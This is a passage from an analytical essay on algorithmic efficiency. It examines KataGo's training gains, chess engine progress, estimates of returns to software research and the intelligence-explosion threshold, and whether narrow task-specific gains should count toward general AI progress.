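The ownership and score targets have the largest factor in the table, and their Go-specific label is the easiest to dispute. Wu calls the targets game-specific but says they illustrate a general heuristic. When an outcome is a sum or combination of smaller events, learning to predict those events is likely to help, because the errors show more precisely what went wrong. Counting the targets as general raises the general factor to 5.9, lowers the Go-specific factor to 1.55, and changes the split to about 80 to 20.

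The heuristic is general, since a programmer could try it on any task whose outcome has identifiable parts. But the factor of 1.65 comes from Go, where the score is a count of points on the board. Chess has no such count, so a chess programmer would have to find other events to predict, and the saving might not be similar. For an estimate of transferable gain, it is therefore safer to count the 1.65 as Go-specific until someone measures the heuristic elsewhere. Someone studying where useful research ideas come from could reasonably count it as general.

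### The unexplained factor of 5.5

The six techniques account for a factor of 9.1, but KataGo's gain over ELF was a factor of about 50. On a log scale, the general techniques make up 32% of the gain, the Go-specific ones make up 24%, and the remaining factor of 5.5 makes up 44%. So even if Wu's labels are right, the general share of the whole gain could be anywhere from 32% to 76%.

Wu suspects that 9.1 is an underestimate, because several techniques were still becoming more effective when the short runs ended. Wu also suggests that some of the difference came from infrastructure and implementation. Reproducing ELF's or AlphaZero's setup of thousands of processors would have allowed a precise comparison, but it was too expensive.

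Bugs alone can make a large difference. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that KataGo's 19-day run overtook the earlier one-week run in little more than three days, on slightly less hardware, after "major bugfixes and minor optimizations". That is roughly a twofold speedup. Both runs were KataGo's, so the comparison doesn't show how much such problems slowed ELF. But fixing a bug in one program usually doesn't speed up any other, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the unexplained part consists of reusable methods.

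KataGo also had features that are not in Wu's table. Its network started small, so the early games took much less compute. It averaged 225 to 400 simulations per move, while ELF used 1,600, and Wu's tests of fixed search lengths went only up to 600. KataGo also varied the starting positions of its self-play games. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, found that varying the starting positions slightly improved AlphaZero in Connect Four.

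In the comparison with Leela Zero, the factor was about 10, so the 9.1 accounts for almost all of it. Leela Zero had also started with a small network, and its slower training avoided some of the overhead of running thousands of processors at once. This is consistent with these two differences explaining part of why ELF used more computation. However, Wu describes the estimates of Leela Zero's computation as highly approximate. Leela Zero had also trained on some games from ELF's networks, and Wu did not count the computation used to produce those games.

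### Problems with removing one component at a time

Wu's product of 9.1 assumes that each technique multiplies efficiency by the same factor whether or not the others are present. Suppose that either of two techniques would cut training compute to a third, but using both brings no further benefit. Removing only one then makes no difference, so each gets a factor of 1 in the ablations, although the pair improves efficiency by a factor of 3. If the techniques work only in combination, removing either one loses the whole improvement. Each then gets a factor of 3, and the product of 9 is three times too large.

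Overlap between a general technique and a Go-specific one would also distort the split. KataGo's global pooling and ladder inputs could overlap, since both bring in information from distant parts of the board. Wu's table doesn't show whether they do, because no ablation removed both.

A better test of the split would need only four training runs: one with all six techniques, one without the Go-specific pair, one without the four general techniques, and one with none of them. If removing the Go-specific pair reduced the gain by the same factor with and without the general techniques, the two groups would be independent and the logarithmic split would be valid. If not, the difference would show how much of the gain belongs to neither group alone. Wu's published ablations include only the first of these runs.

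Another problem with the short ablation runs is that they mostly measured the techniques on small networks. They used the same settings as the main run but stopped at around two days. In the main run, KataGo switched to its third network size after about 1.75 days and to its full size after about 7.5 days.

Global pooling, forced playouts and reply prediction, all general techniques, had little effect early in these runs and more later, and Wu suspects that their value kept growing. If each had reached a factor of 2 by the end of the full run, while the other three techniques stayed the same, the product would have been 28, the general share 72%, and the unexplained factor only 1.8. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that 57% may be too low for the general share in the 19-day run, and that the same six techniques may account for some of the unexplained gain.

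### Evidence from other games

Wu ran all the ablations in Go, so the label "general" was a judgement about where else the techniques might work. Wu expected them to be useful for programs like AlphaZero and perhaps for reinforcement learning more widely. Varied search length and forced playouts apply only to programs that search ahead during training. The other two general techniques change only the network and its training targets. On a log scale, their combined factor of 2.08 accounts for a third of the overall factor of 9.1.

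Trudeau and Bowling tested some of KataGo's techniques in Connect Four by adding them to Go-Exploit, their variant of AlphaZero, which starts many self-play games from positions saved from earlier games. Varied search length and forced playouts with target pruning each improved learning, on average over 30 training runs per version. This supports classifying both as general, but the researchers measured progress per training step, which may not reflect all the computation used by the extra short searches.

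Varying the search length worked less well in chess. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a program from scratch on eight GPUs in two and a half days. Braun tried using 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest, but dropped the method. The short searches used 43% of the search effort without producing positions for the main move training. Braun argues that the trade suits Go because its games are long, so each result takes a lot of computation, whereas chess games are shorter and the network was already learning to predict results well. Mixing search lengths also used the processors inefficiently, since only a quarter of the games were still searching once the short searches had finished.

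Braun's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Varying the search length seemed to help in Connect Four, even though its games last at most 42 moves. Braun also reports no controlled match measuring how much the technique helped or hurt playing strength in chess. Still, a chess programmer has little reason to count Wu's factor of 1.37. Without it, the general factor falls from 3.56 to 2.6, or 43% of the original total on a logarithmic scale, assuming that the other three general techniques save as much in chess as in Go.

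Braun kept those three techniques. The chess network has global pooling and learns to predict the next move's search result, and the program uses forced playouts with target pruning. But Braun did not measure how much each technique affected playing strength. He says only that global pooling seemed to speed up learning, with no clear difference in final strength. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* also trains its networks on several extra targets and mentions similar work in Go. So chess programmers have adopted much of the general group, but no one has published factors for chess to compare with Wu's.

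Other programmers have adapted KataGo to other games. In *KataGomo*, the programmer hzyhhzy describes versions for Hex, Gomoku (five in a row) and many others. One of the basic versions removes captures, scoring and the second player's bonus, so Wu's ownership and score targets no longer apply. Training on one consumer GPU took about 150 days for Hex and about 6 days for Connect Four.

Ecosyste.ms' *katagomo*, a later description of the same project, suggests that the method can match the best programs in almost any board game for under $50, and describes its Gomoku and Hex programs as probably the strongest in the world. It lists as exceptions Reversi, where its version is weaker than traditional engines, and Chinese chess, where another program is much better. These results are good evidence that KataGo's training method works without its Go-specific parts. They don't measure how much the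 general techniques contributed, because an ordinary AlphaZero program with the same computation might also have done well in games that few people had worked on.

### KataGo's later improvements

KataGo's developers kept finding efficiency gains after the 19-day run. According to the project's training history, a third run, which began in December 2019, passed the 19-day run's strength in 12 to 14 days because of better training methods. If the hardware was similar, that is a further gain of about 1.4 to 1.6 times. The third run continued for about five months and finished more than 700 Elo points ahead, but most of that gain came from more training. By 2022, KataGo's networks had used over 15,000 GPU-days, roughly 29 times as much as the 19-day run, so their rating doesn't measure efficiency.

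Most of the later methods would also make sense in other games. KataGo's technical notes describe one that trains more often on positions where the search result differed most from the network's first guess. They call it one of the larger improvements in the third run, and Braun uses a version of it in chess. Another method adds a softened copy of the search's move probabilities as a training target. If the search gives four moves 60%, 36%, 3% and 1%, the softened version might give them 30%, 26%, 14% and 11%. The network has to learn which unlikely moves are better, and this seems to speed up learning considerably.

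One later method does use the patterns of stones on a Go board. During a search, KataGo groups positions by the last two moves and the stones in a 5-by-5 area around the latest one. If a deeper search shows that the network misjudged one position in a group, the program adjusts its evaluations of the others. This adds 30 to 60 Elo points according to the notes, and hzyhhzy removed it from a version for chess-like games. Like several of the later improvements, it makes KataGo stronger during play, so its Elo gain can't simply be combined with Wu's training factors in the split.

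By September 2026, KataGo's public training run had moved to transformers, whose attention already brings in information from the whole board, much as global pooling does. The factor of 1.60 that Wu measured for global pooling may therefore be smaller in a transformer, even though the technique is general.

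## What progress in chess engines says about AI research in general

Splitting KataGo's gain shows how much of it other programs could reuse, but even gains that nobody else can use show how much progress the research effort produced. If chess programmers double an engine's efficiency each time they double their cumulative effort, AI researchers might make similar progress for their effort, even if no language model ever uses the chess programmers' tricks. Forecasters have used chess for this purpose because it has decades of results on a fairly consistent scale, but they disagree about how closely work on chess engines resembles AI research.

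### Chess and Go in a 2013 survey

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) gathered records of progress for MIRI, partly to learn how quickly AI might improve once its progress depends on better algorithms. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is an extra piece the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. Faster hardware seemed to explain about half of the progress in each game. Across all six fields, gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

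It is very uncertain how much of the progress in chess engines came from better software and how much from faster hardware. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, nearly all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. The association had just moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, had just taken the lead. Ratings jumped at about the same time on two other lists that had kept their hardware, so the new program clearly contributed. But the average program on the Swedish list also gained 120 points, which suggests that the faster computer contributed too.

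Grace warned that the six fields were not a fair sample. People tend to write about algorithms that have improved unusually fast, and developers who compete on a measure will improve what it measures faster than other aspects of performance. For example, it is easier to measure a speech recognizer's accuracy in one setting than the range of settings in which it works. Grace therefore expected well-defined measures to overstate the progress people care about, and trusted competitions planned in advance more than comparisons made afterwards.

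The survey also included little about effort. Grace found inputs harder to measure than outputs, because even a one-person chess project borrows ideas from a larger community. A forecaster can't tell from a rate of 50 Elo points a year what would happen if ten times as many people worked on the problem.

### Better software or bigger computers?

Programmers write each chess engine for the computers of its day. A new engine may beat an old one because its methods are better on a computer of any speed, or because they make better use of a newer computer that can search far more positions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to separate these effects in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who carried it out convincingly.

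The proposal was to play two matches. In one, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. This measures progress on the task the old engine's programmers were working on, though it understates what was possible if people stopped writing engines for slow computers. In the other, the new engine runs on new hardware, and the tester finds how much computation the old engine needs to catch up. That figure also includes the new engine's adaptation to bigger computers.

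Christiano wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables if making them had taken more computation than was available to the old engine's programmers. Otherwise, including them would count gains from large computers as gains from human research.

Hippke had already tested a modern engine at the speeds of old computers, and in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) he ran an old engine on a modern computer. Christiano had suggested Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion, but early versions didn't work with current testing software, so Hippke used Rebel 6, another strong program of the 1990s. Rebel played Stockfish overnight and lost all 1,000 games. The gap in strength was too large to measure this way, because a program that never scores could be 1,000 rating points weaker or 2,000.

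Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, a good home processor became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Software therefore contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.

The share of chess engines' Elo gains that hardware could explain depends on whose ratings are used. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computation added 189 points. An independent list that compares many engines put Stockfish 3 and a later version 379 points apart, so hardware could explain half the gap. In the Stockfish team's own matches between versions, the gap was 631 points, so hardware could explain only 30% of it. Hippke concluded that better algorithms explained 50% to 70% of the progress and that testing an engine against its own predecessors inflates its gains. The games all lasted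 30 seconds or less.

Christiano also used Hippke's data to compare Fritz with Stockfish 8, from 2016. He chose a version without a neural network to measure only the computation used during play. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 championship using about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. With modern hardware, it could have won for well under a thousandth of what the winner spent on computation. By this measure, hardware had contributed much more than algorithms.

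The ranking reverses if the target is the strength of engines in 2015, because the old algorithms can hardly reach that level on any computer. Extra computation adds less strength the more an engine already searches. Houdini 3, an engine from the early 2010s, gained about 300 points when its search grew from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move, but only 79 points when it grew from 2 million to 4 million. An old engine given more computation to match a modern one soon reaches the stage where each doubling adds little.

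Christiano thought the factor of 50 was more relevant for judging how suddenly AI might advance. A team that arrived in 1995 with 20 years of extra chess research would have needed a fiftieth of the leader's computation. This large advantage amounts to efficiency growth of only about 20% a year, compared with about 54% a year for Stockfish's 32-fold gain over eight years.

### Is chess a fair sample?

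A commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that even a perfect version of the experiment would provide little evidence about AI. Christiano had chosen chess for its long history and its consistent measure of performance. The commenter objected that these criteria select for slow, steady progress, since a problem solved by one breakthrough never builds up a long record. Christiano agreed that board games were chosen because there was an obvious way to begin working on them, so that work started early. But he thought a consistent measure mostly made the data cleaner and changed the nature of the task only slightly.

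Both arguments have merit, but it is hard to tell in which direction chess is likely to be biased as a measure of AI progress. The critic's argument implies that progress in chess is slower than in a typical field, while Grace's warning implies that progress on a well-measured task is faster.

The critic also described chess progress as a series of narrow tricks, such as compact ways to store positions, better evaluation functions and tables of openings and endings, with no fundamental insights. Christiano answered that machine learning, too, is "a slow accumulation of little tricks". The critic's description is too sweeping, because alpha-beta pruning works in many games and the NNUE network brought a large gain in one step. Christiano's answer is also less convincing than it was in 2021, because Epoch AI now suspects that better data and a few scale-dependent changes explain most of the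 progress in language models.

Still, two fields can get the same return on effort from tricks of different sizes, for example if one finds a hundred small improvements while the other finds three large ones.

The critic's best argument was that problems vary widely in how much they gain from better algorithms. Programmers have known a good method for some problems since the early days of computing, and nearly all later progress on those came from hardware, while for others the method in a single paper cut the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude. A forecaster needs a reason to place advanced AI near chess on this range other than that progress in chess was easy to measure.

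Christiano replied that he knew of very few such leaps on problems people already cared about. This reasonably answers the extreme examples, but it leaves open a wide range of possible returns between them.

Another commenter thought that neural networks had broken the link with older chess research, because the recent gains came mainly from hardware that made large networks practical. Christiano agreed that this would follow if neural network research had nothing in common with other software research, but he had seen no evidence that this was so. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks, but if such returns were rare, he would doubt that they could last in AI even if they had appeared there for a while.

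Christiano compared two forecasters, Alice, who dismisses every field as unrepresentative and so learns nothing, and Bob, who studies many fields. He would bet on Bob. That seems right, but it supports studying many fields, not relying on chess. How much Bob learns from any one field depends on how much returns to effort vary between fields, and measuring that variation requires data on effort as well as results.

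### Estimating returns from Stockfish's test records

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses such data from Stockfish's public records. The engine's developers regularly measure its Elo gain over earlier versions, which provided 255 observations of its strength between 2013 and 2024. To measure effort, the researchers counted the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's platform for testing proposed changes to the engine.

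One formula converts a gain of E Elo points into an efficiency factor of exp(E/143), so each doubling of computation is worth about 99 points. By this formula, the 93-point gain from the first NNUE network is equivalent to having about 1.9 times as much computation.

They then fitted an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity growth:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

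Here A is efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises, and λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. If input and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r also equals the efficiency growth rate divided by the input growth rate.

For Stockfish, the best fit was β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, which gives r = 0.825 (standard error 0.15). Doubling cumulative research input would therefore raise efficiency by a factor of about 1.8.

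A quicker method, dividing the yearly growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by the yearly growth in the number of tests (23%), gives a very different answer of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues reject this figure because the method is reliable only when both quantities grow steadily. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers adopted NNUE, and the number of tests fluctuated. The researchers' own model allows for random variation and sudden jumps.

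The link between tests and progress was statistically significant (p = 0.004), although adding test counts to the model only slightly improved its predictions for the last fifth of the data. The researchers also warn that volunteers may have run more tests when chess programming looked promising, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

The standard error doesn't cover uncertainty in the conversion from Elo to computation. In this model, r is inversely proportional to the number of Elo points per doubling of computation. If a doubling were worth 82 points instead of 99, r would be 1. At 70 points, a figure Hippke used in discussing Christiano's proposal, r would be about 1.2. But Hippke's direct match suggests a lower r. The formula converts the Stockfish team's 631-point gap between versions 3 and 13 into a factor of more than 80, whereas Hippke measured 32. Shrinking all the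 efficiency gains to match would lower r to about 0.65. Seventy points and a factor of 32 are both plausible, so the chess data don't show whether the true value of r is above or below 1.

### Why the threshold is 1

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. If the AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research input I is then proportional to efficiency A, and the equation becomes

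growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

With Stockfish's values, the exponent is −0.084. Each doubling of efficiency therefore cuts the growth rate by about 6%, so after ten doublings efficiency would be growing a little over half as fast as at the start.

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. The same paper's central estimates for computer vision, λ = 1.41 and β = 0.985, would make growth 34% faster after every doubling. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then take about four times as long as the first. No real process could do that, but the calculation shows how much the pace of growth depends on a modest change in r.

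In its summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI calls the chess result "weak evidence against 'foom'", its word for runaway acceleration. The threshold is little more than one standard error above the estimate, so the evidence is weak even if AI research resembles chess programming.

### Evidence from other software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns in four other fields, including SAT solvers, which are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For each field, they had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject.

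| Software | Efficiency doubled about every | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 1½ years | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07, from the standard error |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The researchers had only one observation per field, so they could not check whether the equation fitted. They began with broad assumptions, under which r could easily be anything from 0.03 to 37, and used the single growth rate to narrow the range. Epoch AI therefore gave the most weight to chess, where the data were best. Chess also fits the threshold argument better in one respect, because the Stockfish figures measure the computation needed to run a program, as that argument requires. The vision figures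 measure the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much practice a program needs.

The estimate for SAT solvers is the only one whose interval lies entirely above 1, but the evidence for it is weak. The two-year doubling time for algorithms combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a claim in another paper's abstract that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Grace found gains of only 5% to 15% a year in SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, and much faster progress in retrospective comparisons. At 10% a year, simply dividing the growth rates would give an r of about 1.1 instead of 4.2.

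Later forecasts have combined these fields in different ways. Forethought's 2025 analysis of automated AI research draws on evidence from several kinds of software. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses 1.25 as a typical value for software, citing the estimates for vision and chess among others. That value puts software research above the threshold, whereas the chess estimate alone would put it below.

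The estimates in the table differ by a factor of four. Some of that difference is measurement error, so the true returns may be closer together, but nobody knows how much closer. Until someone does, even a forecaster who knew r for chess exactly would have to allow for a wide range of values of r in AI.

### Estimates for AI itself

More recent work has relied less on chess. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill compare returns in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. When they use published papers to measure effort, the central estimate is above 1 in all three fields, and the whole 90% interval is above 1 for language models.

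They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's own inputs. In continuous growth rates, its spending on computation grew by 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while language-model training became more efficient at a rate of 1.1, or about threefold a year. They estimate that computation accounts for about two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, so

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

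This is close to the chess estimate, though the two use different inputs and measure different kinds of efficiency.

Ho and Whitfill then point out that automation would increase the supply of AI researchers but not of computers for their experiments. If labour contributes a third of research input, doubling the number of researchers raises that input by only 26%. In their simplest model, this divides the effective return by three and puts all their estimates below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the dispute over whether researchers could get around a shortage of computation.

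In February 2026, Epoch AI added that some earlier analyses had used estimates that were too conservative. If the formula for OpenAI uses Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year instead of the threefold rate, r rises to about 2. A third of that is still below 1, so under these assumptions the shortage of computation matters more than the revised rate of progress.

### When the inference from chess would hold

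The Stockfish estimate can apply to AI research only if the number of Fishtest tests reflects the effort behind the engine's progress. But the test count leaves out the shogi programmers' work on NNUE and the Lc0 project's work on the engine that supplied training positions. Erdil and colleagues say one could argue for counting only people who work on leading chess engines, or for counting everyone who works on game-playing programs. A narrow group can grow much faster than the wider field, and counting only that group would then make the return on effort look lower.

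Ho and Whitfill find the same problem in AI. Language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. That idea drew heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the vision researchers' effort.

For returns to research in AI to match those in chess, AI researchers would also need to learn from their experiments about as easily as chess programmers do. A Stockfish developer can test a small change in thousands of fast games and get a clear result. A language-model developer may have to train a large model to find out whether an improvement that worked in a small one still works at full scale. If fast, clear tests are a major reason for Stockfish's progress, returns in AI will be lower than in chess, unless AI researchers have many more good ideas left to find.

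The relationship would also have to hold far outside the range of the data. Fishtest's workload grew by 23% a year, while automating research could increase the number of researchers by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill note that the Jones equation has no limit on how much work people can do in parallel. It therefore predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes if enough researchers start at once, although real researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

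Finally, better AI software would have to speed up AI research. Chess provides no test of this link, because a stronger Stockfish doesn't write the next version. Cunningham and colleagues treat the link separately. In their model, progress sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research effort, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms.

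They estimate the third number from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, and find that capability rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of computation. Reaching the threshold would require each extra point to raise research effort by about 15%. Their rough calculation from the past two years of AI progress suggests that the actual increase is smaller. Chess data are relevant only to the first of the three numbers, so even a value of r well above 1 for Stockfish would not be enough to predict runaway progress in AI.

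## Whether narrow gains should count toward general AI efficiency

An efficiency gain that applies only to chess may be evidence about returns to research, but it doesn't increase a language-model developer's effective compute. Some researchers would therefore exclude or discount such gains, while others think the usual measures of progress miss something much larger.

### The argument for leaving them out

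In Epoch AI's May 2023 essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Matthew Barnett argued that narrow gains should not count. Most data on algorithmic progress in machine learning then came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. Researchers can reduce the computation needed for a given ImageNet score by finding better learning methods for all kinds of task or methods that help only on ImageNet. Barnett cares about the general methods, so he expects the rate of progress on any single narrow task to overstate general progress.

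In logarithms, his reasoning is:

measured gain on a task = general gain + task-specific gain

Developers drop methods that make their results worse, so the task-specific part of a measured efficiency gain is rarely negative. If general methods halve the computation three times and ImageNet-only methods halve it once more, the measured gain is a factor of 16, but the general gain is a factor of 8. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* compares growing effective compute with an estimate of the compute human-level AI would require, so counting task-specific gains as general progress would make its forecast date too early.

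However, the equation assumes that general methods help every task equally. Suppose a new method improves efficiency by a factor of 20 in language modelling but only 2 in chess, and chess programmers add tricks worth a factor of 3. Chess then shows a gain of 6, which understates what the general method did for language models. Barnett's claim is therefore more likely to hold for narrow tasks on average than for any particular one. Grace warns that people tend to measure fast-moving fields, which is another reason to expect narrow gains to overstate general ones on average.

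### Making a task possible, then making it cheap

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one commenter doubted that general and specific progress can be clearly separated. The commenter's example was mixed-integer programming, which seems general because people can express many planning tasks in it. The commenter suspected that most improvements to the solvers exploit the structure of special classes of problem, and wondered whether such improvements count as general progress.

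The same commenter suggested that a general method typically makes a problem feasible first, and focused work on that problem then makes solving it efficient. Go fits this pattern well. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could learn the game without human examples, and Wu later achieved this kind of learning with about one-fiftieth of the computation, partly by using techniques tied to Go.

The commenter still thought general methods mattered more for Barnett's forecast, because they fire the "starting gun" for each task. That is a reasonable concession, but narrow gains also have a role in the sequence. Barnett's essay is about when AI will automate a wide variety of tasks, and he allows that a set of narrow programs could change the world before any single general system does. If 100 teams each find a trick that cuts the cost of their own task to a third, a measure that excludes narrow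 gains would show no progress on any of the 100 tasks.

Whether this matters for the future depends on how much separate engineering each new task will need. Barnett told another commenter that he expects large general models to need only a little adaptation to do nearly any job competently. He also had some sympathy for the view that AI innovations will keep transferring poorly between fields, as most past innovations have, and gave it as one reason he put some probability on very late dates.

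### Discounting by half

A forecaster who expects only part of a measured gain to carry over can discount it. According to a commenter in the same discussion, Tom Davidson's model of how AI could accelerate the economy and AI research does this. Its central estimate starts from efficiency growth of about 1.7 times a year, measured on ImageNet, and halves that rate because today's progress might not generalize to much more advanced systems.

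The halving applies to the logarithm, so the discounted rate is √1.7, or about 1.3 times a year. Over ten years, a rate of 1.7 compounds to a factor of about 200, and a rate of 1.3 to about 14. The commenter estimated that assuming a rate of 2 instead of 1.3 would bring the model's dates forward by about three years.

A discount at least allows for narrow gains counting in part, rather than fully or not at all. But one half is a judgement, and there is little evidence for a better figure. KataGo's ablations put the general share of the explained gain at 57%, which is close to one half, but that figure depends on Wu's labels rather than on tests outside Go. There is also no reason to expect one discount to suit every application, since a method may save a lot in a similar game and nothing in language modelling.

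### How 300,000 became 7.5 million

The ImageNet figure that Davidson discounted comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown also reported gains in two games. About a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same level in Go with one-eighth of the computation. A second version of OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, followed the first within a few months and needed one-fifth as much computation. Hernandez and Brown warn that these rates belong to a different regime, because each mostly reflects one research group's work over a short period. The warning is needed because efficiency in Dota 2 doubled every 25 days, a pace that would multiply it by about 25,000 over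 a full year.

Neither game figure clearly reflects a narrow technique. AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's symmetry trick and most of its Go-specific settings, so its saving must have come from something else. In Dota 2, OpenAI repeatedly changed the first program's network during training. The second run used the final network design and took less than a third as long, as Dorner (2021) points out in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*. Part of the factor of 5 therefore came from knowing from the start which design to use. A gain measured in only one game can still come from methods that work elsewhere, or from no new method at all.

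Hernandez and Brown's best-known estimate is for growth in the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018:

300,000 × 25 = 7,500,000

The figure of 7.5 million is the product of a 300,000-fold increase in the physical computation used by the largest training runs and a 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet by 2018. A new network raised the ImageNet gain to 44-fold the following year. The product does not include the gains in Go and Dota 2, so removing them from the record would not change it.

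The product assumes that efficiency gains in image classification carry over to other kinds of AI. Its factor of 25 comes from classifying photographs, but the experiments it describes include AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and language systems. Hernandez and Brown argue that the ImageNet gains came from fairly task-agnostic ideas, such as residual connections, networks with fewer connections between their parts, and better choices of network size. But they concede that progress has a "domain specific component" and that these ideas might save little computation on some tasks, including certain kinds of reasoning.

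The table shows how their estimate would change under narrower readings of the ImageNet gain.

| Share of the ImageNet gain that carries over (in logarithms) | Efficiency factor | Growth in effective compute, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 7.5 million |
| Half | 5 | 1.5 million |
| None | 1 | 300,000 |

Excluding the whole ImageNet gain removes only 4.6 of the 23 doublings of effective compute in Hernandez and Brown's estimate, or 20%, because physical computation grew so fast in those years. Whether to count narrow gains matters more today. If computation grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold to 10-fold, algorithms account for roughly 40% to 60% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms.

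Hernandez and Brown think their estimate of a 25-fold efficiency gain is probably too low, because it leaves out the progress that first made each capability possible. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, so nobody knows how much computation the older methods would have needed to do so. They give the example of scaling up DQN, an early neural network program for Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo, which could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation or more. They suggest that new capabilities might represent efficiency gains of 100-fold or greater, and they expect this omission to outweigh any error from treating ImageNet as typical. Multiplying their estimate of 7.5 million-fold growth in effective training compute by 100 would give 750 million.

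OpenAI's summary of the work describes two stages of progress that resemble the forum commenter's sequence. Researchers first use a lot of compute to reach a new capability, and refinements then greatly reduce the compute it requires.

The argument is convincing that these measurements understate progress, since one that starts when a task is first solved can't include the work that led to the solution. But the size of the omission is a guess. Any method looks enormously efficient compared with trying every possible game of Go, and Hernandez and Brown themselves warn that such comparisons can produce astronomical numbers with little meaning.

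A measure that included first-time capabilities would also include more narrow gains. AlphaGo learned from human games and used handmade Go features, so part of any 1,000-fold advantage over DQN would apply only to Go. Underestimating progress for one reason cancels out overestimating it for another only if the two errors happen to be the same size.

### Weighting gains by use

Economists have a related problem when they ask how much an improvement in one industry raises the productivity of a whole economy. They measure total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all the labour, equipment and other inputs combined. Charles Hulten published the standard answer in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended his theorem to cover large changes. In its original form, Baqaee and Farhi write it as

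d log TFP = Σ λᵢ d log Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and "d log" means a small proportional change. The Domar weight, λᵢ, is the producer's sales divided by GDP. If an industry with sales equal to 2% of GDP becomes 1% more productive, the whole economy becomes about 0.02% more productive. The theorem assumes an efficient economy.

Domar weights can add up to more than 1. Mukoyama (2021) explains in *Hulten's Theorem* that each weight divides a producer's sales, including sales to other producers, by the value of final goods alone. Suppose a farm sells $40 of wheat to a bakery, which sells $100 of bread, and nobody produces anything else. The farm's weight is 0.4 and the bakery's is 1. A total above 1 makes sense because better farming and better baking both make bread cheaper. A general language model that many products build on is in much the same position as the farm.

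The theorem is about economies, and applying it to AI efficiency is only an analogy. Suppose developers spend equal amounts of computation on 100 tasks, and a new technique makes one of them 100 times cheaper. How much more efficient AI has become overall depends on how people respond:

| How people respond | One task becomes 100× cheaper | Every task becomes 2× cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| They keep doing the same amount of each task | 1.01× | 2× |
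| They keep spending 1% of the total on each task | 1.05× | 2× |
| They shift spending strongly toward cheaper tasks | 1.99× | 2× |

If people do the same amount of everything, making a task that accounts for 1% of spending 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost from 100 units to 99.01, a saving of about 1%. Making the task free would save only 1%. If spending shares stay constant instead, people do 100 times as much of that task for the same money, and the overall gain is 100 raised to the power of the task's share, 100^0.01, or about 1.05. Hulten's formula gives the same answer when shares never change. Averaging the logarithms of gains across tasks therefore assumes constant spending shares.

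The third row assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2, so halving a task's relative cost makes people do four times as much of it relative to the others. In this row, the cheaper task grows from 1% of spending to about half. A narrow gain can be worth almost as much as a general one if people can replace other work with the task it improves. Better chess play is a poor substitute for medical advice or computer code, so the first two rows are more realistic for game programs.

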